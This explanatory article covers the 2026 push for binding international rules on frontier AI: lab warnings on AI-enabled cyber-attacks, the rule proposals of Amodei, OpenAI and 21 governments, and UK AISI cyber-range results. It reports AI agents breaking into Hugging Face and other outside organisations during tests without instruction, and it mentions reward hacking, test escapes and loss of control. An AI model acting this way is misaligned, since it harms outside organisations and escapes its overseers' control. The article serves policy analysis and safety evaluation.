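# Calls for binding international rules on frontier AI after the labs' warnings of AI-enabled cyber-attacks

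## What binding international rules on AI would be, and how the demand for them arose

Binding international rules on artificial intelligence would be legal duties that apply to AI companies in more than one country and that a public authority can enforce. The debate mainly concerns the few companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the summer of 2026 these companies warned that attackers would soon use AI to break into computer systems far more often, and some of them disclosed that their own AI had broken into outside organisations during tests. Lab employees, campaigners, governments and several of the labs' chief executives asked for limits on the technology, and increasingly for legally binding ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks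 after the best known of these appeals.

### Labs, models and agents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. A frontier lab is a company that trains such models. The best model of 2023 would no longer count, so a legislator who wants to regulate "frontier models" has to specify a test. The test might be the amount of computing used in training, or a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of ability (such as finding unknown software flaws unaided) at which extra safeguards or limits apply.

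A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for any input. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can run the model, so labs worry about theft. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the highly restricted computing clusters that Anthropic has set up to make the weights of its most sensitive models harder to steal. Other developers publish their models' weights. People can download such an open-weight model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

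An AI agent is a model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a command line and a set of passwords. The agent runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, and may continue for hours with little human direction. Labs often run many agents at once, and people writing about the 2026 incidents call such a group a swarm.

### How a lab builds a model, and where a rule can attach

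In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model starts with random weights. The lab's software feeds it an enormous amount of text, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right fragment more likely. After weeks or months, the model has broad knowledge but isn't specialized for any particular task.

Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or finding a security hole, and a grader (often another piece of software) scores each attempt. The lab then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of an agent's ability to complete long tasks comes from this stage. A familiar hazard of this training is that a model may learn to get high scores without doing the task.

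Internal use begins before any customer has the model. Staff test it, including for its ability to hack, and use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. Using AI to build more capable AI is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form no human takes part. At release, the lab sells access to the model or, if it is open-weight, publishes its weights. In practice the stages overlap, because labs test throughout and a model may go back for more reinforcement learning after staff have started using it.

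A rule has to take effect at some point along this line. A licence to sell takes effect only at release, so it does not restrict what a lab does before then. Such a licence would not by itself have prevented the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI code, because OpenAI's agents broke in during internal tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would take effect earlier. According to Mathur, companies would have to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release.

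A pause can also apply to one stage of a model's development while others continue, so the word "paused" alone doesn't identify which activity stopped. At the release stage, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. For internal use, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* to ridicule the length of the wait.

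Amodei avoids the word and calls instead for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training.

### People who attack with AI, and agents that attack unasked

Public debate about AI and hacking often treats two different things as one. In an AI-enabled attack, people choose a victim and use AI to do much of the work. In August 2026, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter that begins with a warning about such attacks. The signatories predict that these attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and name hospitals and water treatment plants among the places at risk, according to the text in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Three months later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister,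 told a parliamentary committee that AI tools had enabled an attack that hobbled the Department for Work and Pensions. The authorities did not yet know who was behind it, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

In an unauthorised agent action, an agent belonging to a lab or a tester breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter. In the Hugging Face case, hacking was part of the cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI's agents were taking part in. But OpenAI meant to keep them inside an isolated environment, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that they had no instruction to target Hugging Face. KTVU reports that Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 of their own test runs that month and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations.

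Press coverage confuses the categories in both directions. Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report about the August letter under a headline about "Rogue AI". Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* lists the break-in by OpenAI's agents among fears of AI *misuse*, though nobody was misusing the agents.

The mixing is partly understandable, because the same ability lets a model break into a company for a criminal or during a badly sealed test. The victim may not be able to tell which has happened. Hugging Face detected an intruder about a week before OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI. When agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce noted that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but declined to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence.

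The remedies still differ. Hacking a hospital with AI is already a crime in most countries, so a new rule against AI-enabled attacks would instead cover who may use a powerful model, what the model must refuse to do, and how quickly defenders get tools and repairs. A rule against unauthorised agent actions would apply to the lab and cover how it isolates its tests, monitors its agents and reports escapes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes much the same division. He ties misuse to developers' safeguards and testing, and loss of control to careful training, how well developers can see inside a model, and whether they are willing "(or required)" to hold it back. A strict rule on isolating tests would not affect a gang running an open-weight model abroad, and screening customers would not help if an agent escaped before the lab had any customers for it.

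"Persistent" also has two meanings in the warnings. An attack may be persistent because it stays in a system after the owner discovers it. The intruder has left hidden accounts or spare copies of its program, so cleaning one machine or changing one password does not remove it. Amodei uses this sense when he worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a "persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control). An attack may also be persistent because the attackers use AI to find a new hole each time defenders close one. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported Burnham's claim that November 2026 saw more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. That claim is relevant to the second sense, but it does not show whether any single intruder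 was hard to remove. The two men were also describing different attackers, since agents would create Amodei's botnet without being asked to.

### Three routes to an international rule

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings from technology companies require urgent international legal efforts. No world legislature exists. UN General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision. Neither body enacts laws for companies. The UN also has two newer forums for AI, a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a dialogue in which governments discuss what to do. Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, traces both to a 2024 agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The G20, the group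 of large economies, cannot legislate either. Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Whether that compact would bind anyone would depend on the form governments gave it.

"International legislation" on AI can therefore mean several things. One is a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. To apply its rules to companies, those states would normally pass domestic laws, and national regulators would inspect companies and punish violations. A lab in a country that did not join would have no obligations under the treaty. Treaties also tend to move slowly, while AI advances quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Unlike a voluntary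 commitment, which a lab's board can decide to drop, a treaty gives other governments standing to object, because a state that ignores it breaches its obligations to every other party.

Governments can also pass separate national laws written to a common standard, without a treaty. Bank capital rules spread this way. The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors without legal authority of its own, publishes standards, and its members write them into their own rulebooks. This route best fits OpenAI's request for "harmonized frameworks" and the British plan to have the country's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, publish details of new international standards for the G20 to discuss. A legislature that enacted the standard could later weaken it without breaking a promise to anyone. While the law was in force, however, a lab in that country could not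 opt out, and a regulator could fine it or stop it from going ahead, powers that a voluntary commitment does not give.

A large jurisdiction can also legislate alone for every company that wants to sell there. The European Union's AI Act is the leading example. Foreign companies must comply or give up the market, whether or not their home governments agree. A company that defies such a law can lose its customers there, which is a stronger deterrent than the loss of reputation that may follow from abandoning a voluntary commitment. Because the law depends on sales, it may not cover a lab that keeps a model for its own use or stays out of the market altogether.

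António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has said that rules should apply to AI as they do to toys, aviation or shipping, according to *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026). These industries are regulated in different ways. Treaties underlie aviation and shipping rules, while toy safety rests largely on the law of each market where a toy is sold. The legal form of a rule does not determine its content. A treaty might require only incident reports, while a national statute might forbid training runs.

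Voluntary commitments can have some legal consequences. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an otherwise scornful commentary on Anthropic's delay, points out that a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, and takes the company's mention of the delay in its prospectus as a reason to believe that something really changed. Securities law can punish the company for a false statement, but it does not require the company to delay anything, and it places no duty on a rival that never made the promise.

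### Chronology

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes an open letter asking labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **21 July 2026:** OpenAI announces that its own AI broke into Hugging Face.
- **By 29 July 2026:** More than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies call for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development, as reported by Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*.
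- **27 August 2026:** More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish the open letter on AI-enabled attacks, which The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) describes as a call for a global effort on cyber defence.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- **29 September 2026:** Leading labs sign a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police", in the words of Ya Libnan's reprint.
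- **30 November 2026:** Burnham calls for an international agreement to keep AI under human control.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

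## What labs, governments and campaigners have asked for

### The August letter

The signatories of the open letter of 27 August 2026, which OpenAI hosts, asked each of four groups almost entirely for money, tools or repair work, and did not ask for any new law. OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’* counted 116 signatories at launch, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft among them, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

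They ask every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident already under way and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. Where a security patch to an old system would interrupt an essential service, they ask the owner to protect the system in other ways. They want security companies to keep testing defences against the newest models and to help hospitals and water utilities install AI tools. They ask the labs to supply defenders with models, funding and training, and to make sure people can trace an AI agent to whoever is accountable for it. They want governments to share intelligence about threats, coordinate the response to incidents across borders, pay for defences at services that can't afford them, and "impose costs on attackers".

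Parts of this would involve legislatures, which would have to approve the funding, and penalising attackers would presumably mean prosecutions or sanctions. But none of it would restrict what a lab may train, use internally or sell. If anything, the signatories want capable models to reach more people. They ask governments to speed up "trusted access" programmes, in which labs give vetted defenders cyber abilities that they withhold from the public. They write that the worldwide advance of these abilities "can be a net positive". Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) found no funding amounts in the letter, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* found no deadlines or binding commitments.

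TechInformed points out that OpenAI had published its full technical report on the Hugging Face break-in the day before the letter, but the letter is almost entirely about attacks by people. Only the lines on tracing and monitoring agents have much bearing on a lab's own agents escaping its control. The labs asked for laws in other documents, most of which come from two companies.

### Amodei's proposals for American law

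In June 2025 Amodei was still asking for little more than disclosure. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reported that he urged the White House to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and require leading firms to disclose their safety policies. The article also mentioned that the head of Google DeepMind had recently called for internationally agreed rules, so at least one lab leader had called for them well before the incidents of 2026.

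A year later Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. His main evidence in *Policy on the AI Exponential* was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed people who run banks and infrastructure. He asked for "more serious and binding regulation" modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States.

Under the June proposal, a lab that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing would have to submit it to a qualified third party for testing. This might be a government agency, or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or deter the model's deployment, but only because of those four risks and with protections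 against political favouritism. Labs would also have to protect their weights to a high standard and report safety incidents promptly. These rules would be American law. Amodei says most of his recommendations are relevant to the rest of the world, but he does not ask other countries to adopt them.

He took in more of the world in September, after the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and a different set of parties has to act in each:

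1. Each lab admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this on its own, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other labs.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult without government support. He probably has competition law in mind, since it restricts agreements between rivals.
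3. The United States and other democracies "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible".

Only the last step would apply to a lab in China, and he hedges that step the most. He mentions no treaty, institution or penalty in his summary of it.

In the five principles of 30 November he returned to domestic legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out all five, and they would apply only to frontier companies:

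1. A lab assesses risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators may block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier lab has to admit embedded evaluators, on the pattern of bank supervision.
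4. A lab that has built a much more capable model waits before using it to build the next one.
5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds. A lab that crosses one without a matching improvement in safety may not go on to train or deploy the model.

The June plan gave the government a say over deployment. The November plan extends this to training and internal use, where a lab's own agents have caused trouble so far.

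Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as insisting that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm its carelessness causes. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts the first two principles. He argues that the large labs already test their models before release, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. He adds that a company could probably satisfy a risk-assessment rule only on paper.

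### The 60 to 90 day wait

The fourth principle is the most concrete limit on speed that any lab leader has proposed. For 60 to 90 days after a lab finishes a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", its staff could not use the model to make future frontier models more capable. According to Diario TI, they could still use it for safety work. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants the delay to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and it would give people time to examine each model before it is used to develop another.

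How much this wait would slow AI development is disputed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delay using a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, and assumed that the rule began in January 2027. In the median run, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that both numbers are highly uncertain. He also assumed, generously, that the wait applied to every incremental improvement. Amodei would apply it only to "significantly" more capable models, so a lab that improved its models in many small steps might seldom have to wait. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed periods were "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for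 AI Slowdown* (2026).

Lifland still supports the wait and would make it longer, but he disagrees with the fifth principle. He would cap the computing that labs may use for AI research, whereas Amodei prefers to block particular models that cross a threshold without enough safety work. Amodei's method depends on someone judging how dangerous a model is. Two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can do this reliably, and that regulators would end up approving dangerous work. A cap on computing would not require that judgement for each model, but it would slow safe research as well as dangerous research.

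The larger disagreement is over whether American law could be enough. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, the United States might be able to slow down for that long and still stay ahead of China, and a domestic statute would achieve much of what is needed. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than he thinks the American lead would allow, so he believes a deal with China is probably necessary. He complains that Amodei mentions international coordination only sparingly, but concedes that Amodei never says outright that a domestic slowdown would suffice. The need for an international rule depends largely on how hard the safety problem is, and both men are guessing about that.

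Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the think tank LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only where they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Both provisions conflict with the principles Amodei published a month later. Bullock told Common Dreams that he expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws, though he would love to be wrong. Amodei has since promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities, so the company's position on the next serious federal bill should help show whether Bullock is right.

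### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI called for binding rules later, on 9 September, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. OpenAI wants common testing standards, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) also lists pre-deployment evaluation gates, which are checks a model would have to go through before release. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not name a federal bill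 it wanted Congress to pass.

OpenAI wants the rules to apply only to the few firms that build the most powerful models, and it does not want legislators to use them to restrict open models. A criminal could therefore carry out an AI-enabled attack with an open-weight model that OpenAI's preferred law might not cover. Critics close to the White House worry instead that the rules would protect the big labs from smaller competitors.

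OpenAI says it will support state laws until Congress acts. It endorsed four Californian bills, some of which it had lobbied against, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them the same day. Neither requires much of frontier labs. Under SB 813, a state agency will draw up criteria for designating independent evaluators, but developers do not have to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the law. The other two bills deal with screening orders for synthetic genes and with chatbots used by children.

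OpenAI has been cautious about rules beyond the United States. It is "increasingly convinced that compatible international standards will be necessary", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, and it wants the United States to set credible standards at home so that the country can lead abroad. "Compatible" standards and the "harmonized frameworks" that OpenAI has also requested suggest matching national laws rather than a treaty.

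In November the company's leaders went further on substance and became vaguer about law. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on common limits to capability. They would commit not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he would measure progress partly by perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text. To calculate it for a passage of N tokens (words or pieces of words), one takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

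perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p )

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a common limit would bar developers from training any model that scores below an agreed number.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number and takes fairly little computing power to measure. Two labs' scores are comparable only if both labs use the same text and correct for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. Labs normally want a good score, but under such a limit a lab close to the floor gains from a bad one, so someone outside the lab would probably have to run the test. Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

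Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, turned this into company policy on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose two principles for shared industry standards. The first is to set limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control, though these limits can change over time. The second is that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing a capability threshold. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

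Neither principle is backed by a law or an enforcer, which seems at odds with Lehane's statement that voluntary commitments were no longer adequate. The two are compatible if an industry standard comes first and a statute follows, and in September OpenAI described voluntary standards as a complement to government oversight. Still, OpenAI wants Congress to make testing and reporting compulsory for every frontier lab, but has so far asked its competitors to agree to the measure that could stop a lab from building something. Its leaders also complained on 30 November that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards, and an agreement among competitors would not solve that problem unless someone checked compliance.

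### Governments

On 22 September, the Dutch government published a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. It is the closest any group of governments has come to asking for an international regulator. The signatories include Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission, and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain and Singapore. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three requests.

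The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety measures, including mandatory testing before release and assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional bodies to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure countries in every region can get trusted evaluations. They also want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "consider" a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

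The third request points towards a treaty, because a body that verifies compliance needs commitments to verify. But the leaders ask other states only to consider it, and the body they describe could call a meeting but not stop a training run. The "mandatory" testing would have to come from national or European law, because the statement is not binding.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the signatories have direct authority over very few of the companies they most want to regulate. Singapore could ban the sale of an untested model but could not inspect one that a lab keeps for its own use in California. The Commission has more leverage than the other signatories because it already enforces the AI Act across a market the labs would not want to lose. The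 act applies in France even though France did not sign.

A day later, Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council, as AP reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). A briefing does not oblige the Council's members to act.

Burnham said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency, Stanciuc reports. So the British government stayed out of one international appeal while preparing its own, which became the "Manchester Compact". The plan has the advantage that the G20 includes the United States and China, though their presence will also make strict terms harder to agree.

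President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. The Straits Times expects him to clash with the incoming Congress, after large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections. Some lawmakers are discussing a dedicated Senate committee on AI. A Congress friendlier to AI rules matters more for a national law than for a treaty, because Congress can pass a statute and, with enough votes, override a veto, while a treaty needs a president willing to negotiate and ratify it as well as the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

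The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI. The American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" along with an incident-reporting hotline. China's statement uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for steps to establish the hotline. A hotline could help if a swarm of AI agents from one country broke into systems in the other, because the victim's government would have someone to call. But it doesn't limit what labs in either country may build, so China's agreement to it reveals little about whether Beijing would accept such a limit.

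### Those who want more

Some of the labs' staff asked for an international framework in the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, before their chief executives did. Amodei links to their website when he introduces the phrase in his September essay. He kept the letter's goal of slowing frontier development, but put the international part last in his plan and presented it as the most doubtful.

Campaigners had been asking for more than that since the year before. The 2025 *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers gave examples of possible prohibitions without insisting on any. The examples CoinGeek listed included bans on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons and on the "uncontrolled release" of cyber-offensive agents that could disrupt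 critical infrastructure. The second example is fairly close to the worries of 2026, though its wording fits a developer who publishes a dangerous agent better than one whose agent escapes from a test.

Also in 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The signatories did not specify who should impose the ban. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, issued in March 2026, AI experts, Nobel laureates and former heads of government urged governments worldwide to treat the gap in AI governance as a crisis.

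US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation was in place. The bill is probably the strictest of the 2026 demands for binding law, but because it is national, a lab with no presence in the United States could carry on. Its effect would also depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence, since existing models already surpass most people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others.

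Amodei responds to such proposals by saying that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first is an objection to pausing unilaterally, so a binding agreement that included China would greatly weaken it. thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, a pause lacks only an international agreement, and the labs should be pressing for one. If not, his opposition rests on the other two reasons, and a treaty would not change his mind.

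Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders are determined to race, he thinks American labs should resume as slowly as they can without losing. The plan depends on China's leaders seeing the pause as a sign of good faith, but they might see it as a chance to catch up.

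Few of these people and governments are asking for a binding international instrument. The red-lines campaigners want one, and Lifland wants a negotiated slowdown deal. The employees' framework might be binding and international, and the 21 governments raise the possibility of a body that could check compliance. Most of the other demands would lead to national law or no law.

| Actor and date | Demand | Legal form | Reach |
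| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red-lines campaigners, 2025 | Agreed prohibitions, with enforcement, by the end of 2026 | International agreement | All states that join |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Third-party testing and power to block deployment | US statute | National |
| Lab employees, July 2026 | A framework able to slow frontier development | Unspecified | International |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and others, 27 August | Stronger cyber defences, funding, model access for defenders | None | Worldwide appeal |
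| OpenAI, 9 September | Testing, independent assessment, incident reporting | US statute, with "compatible" standards abroad | National first |
| Amodei, 12 September | Embedded evaluators, then coordination among democracies, then with authoritarian states | Company promise first, government action later | Company to global |
| Sanders and Casar, September | Ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause | US statute | National |
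| 21 countries and the European Commission, 22 September | Mandatory testing, common standards, possible new body | Political statement | International |
| United States and China, September | Incident hotline and dialogue | Arrangement between governments | Two countries |
| UK, from September | Global agreement through the G20 | Undecided | International |
| Pachocki, Altman and Brockman, November | Common limits on capability | Industry standard | All frontier developers that agree |
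| Amodei, 30 November | Five principles, including the 60 to 90 day wait | US statute, as a minimum for the states | National |
| Lifland, 1 December | Immediate pause, then a joint slowdown | US action followed by an international deal | United States, then China |

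## How well tests and observed attacks support the warnings

Two of the warnings behind the calls for binding rules are testable forecasts. The August letter on OpenAI's website predicted far more widespread and sophisticated attacks "in the coming months". In September, Amodei worried that a swarm of agents could build an internet-wide botnet within six to twelve months. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

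The letter's forecast is about what attackers will do. It has no number or end date, so there is no set date by which it would have failed, but a winter without a clear rise in AI-enabled attacks would count heavily against it. Amodei's forecast is about what a swarm could do, and covers March to September 2027. He may be right about the capability even if no such botnet appears in that period, so the evidence on his forecast has to come largely from tests.

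### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are networks of computers that it builds for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from the first look around to control of the whole network, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Testers give the model network access and tell it to attack, and it then works alone until it finishes or has used 100 million tokens. Unlike ordinary hacking puzzles, which test one skill at a time, a range requires the model to string together dozens of steps across many machines.

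AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step hacking test, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version of Mythos finished the test in 6 of 10 runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a test range that simulates an industrial control system.

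The May score on The Last Ones is weak evidence that Mythos improved, because each version had only ten runs. Nine of the twenty runs succeeded, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would get six or more of those successes about 18% of the time by luck. A low success rate is also not very reassuring, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. On a real network the tries would not be independent, because a failed attempt may alert the owner.

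AISI points out that The Last Ones range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its machines run automated protection software, and AISI planted no route for the attacker to find. The task is to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2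 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is not a plausible explanation for a difference this large.

| Date in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
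| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth) |
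| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At the lower price, attacking a thousand such networks would cost about $168,000, a small sum for a state and within reach of a successful criminal gang.

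Zero Energy still leaves out much of what a real company network would have. Nobody was on duty to detect the intruder and respond. AISI had turned off one of the standard Windows protections because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. A set-up error also gave both Astra models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI describing this as "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the models could break in from outside.

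AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same help. But someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads an open-weight model of similar ability, can remove the safeguards, so the test conditions are fairly realistic for that kind of attacker.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Help Net Security, he thought the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks on their own. AISI regards its results as a minimum because better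 tools, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them.

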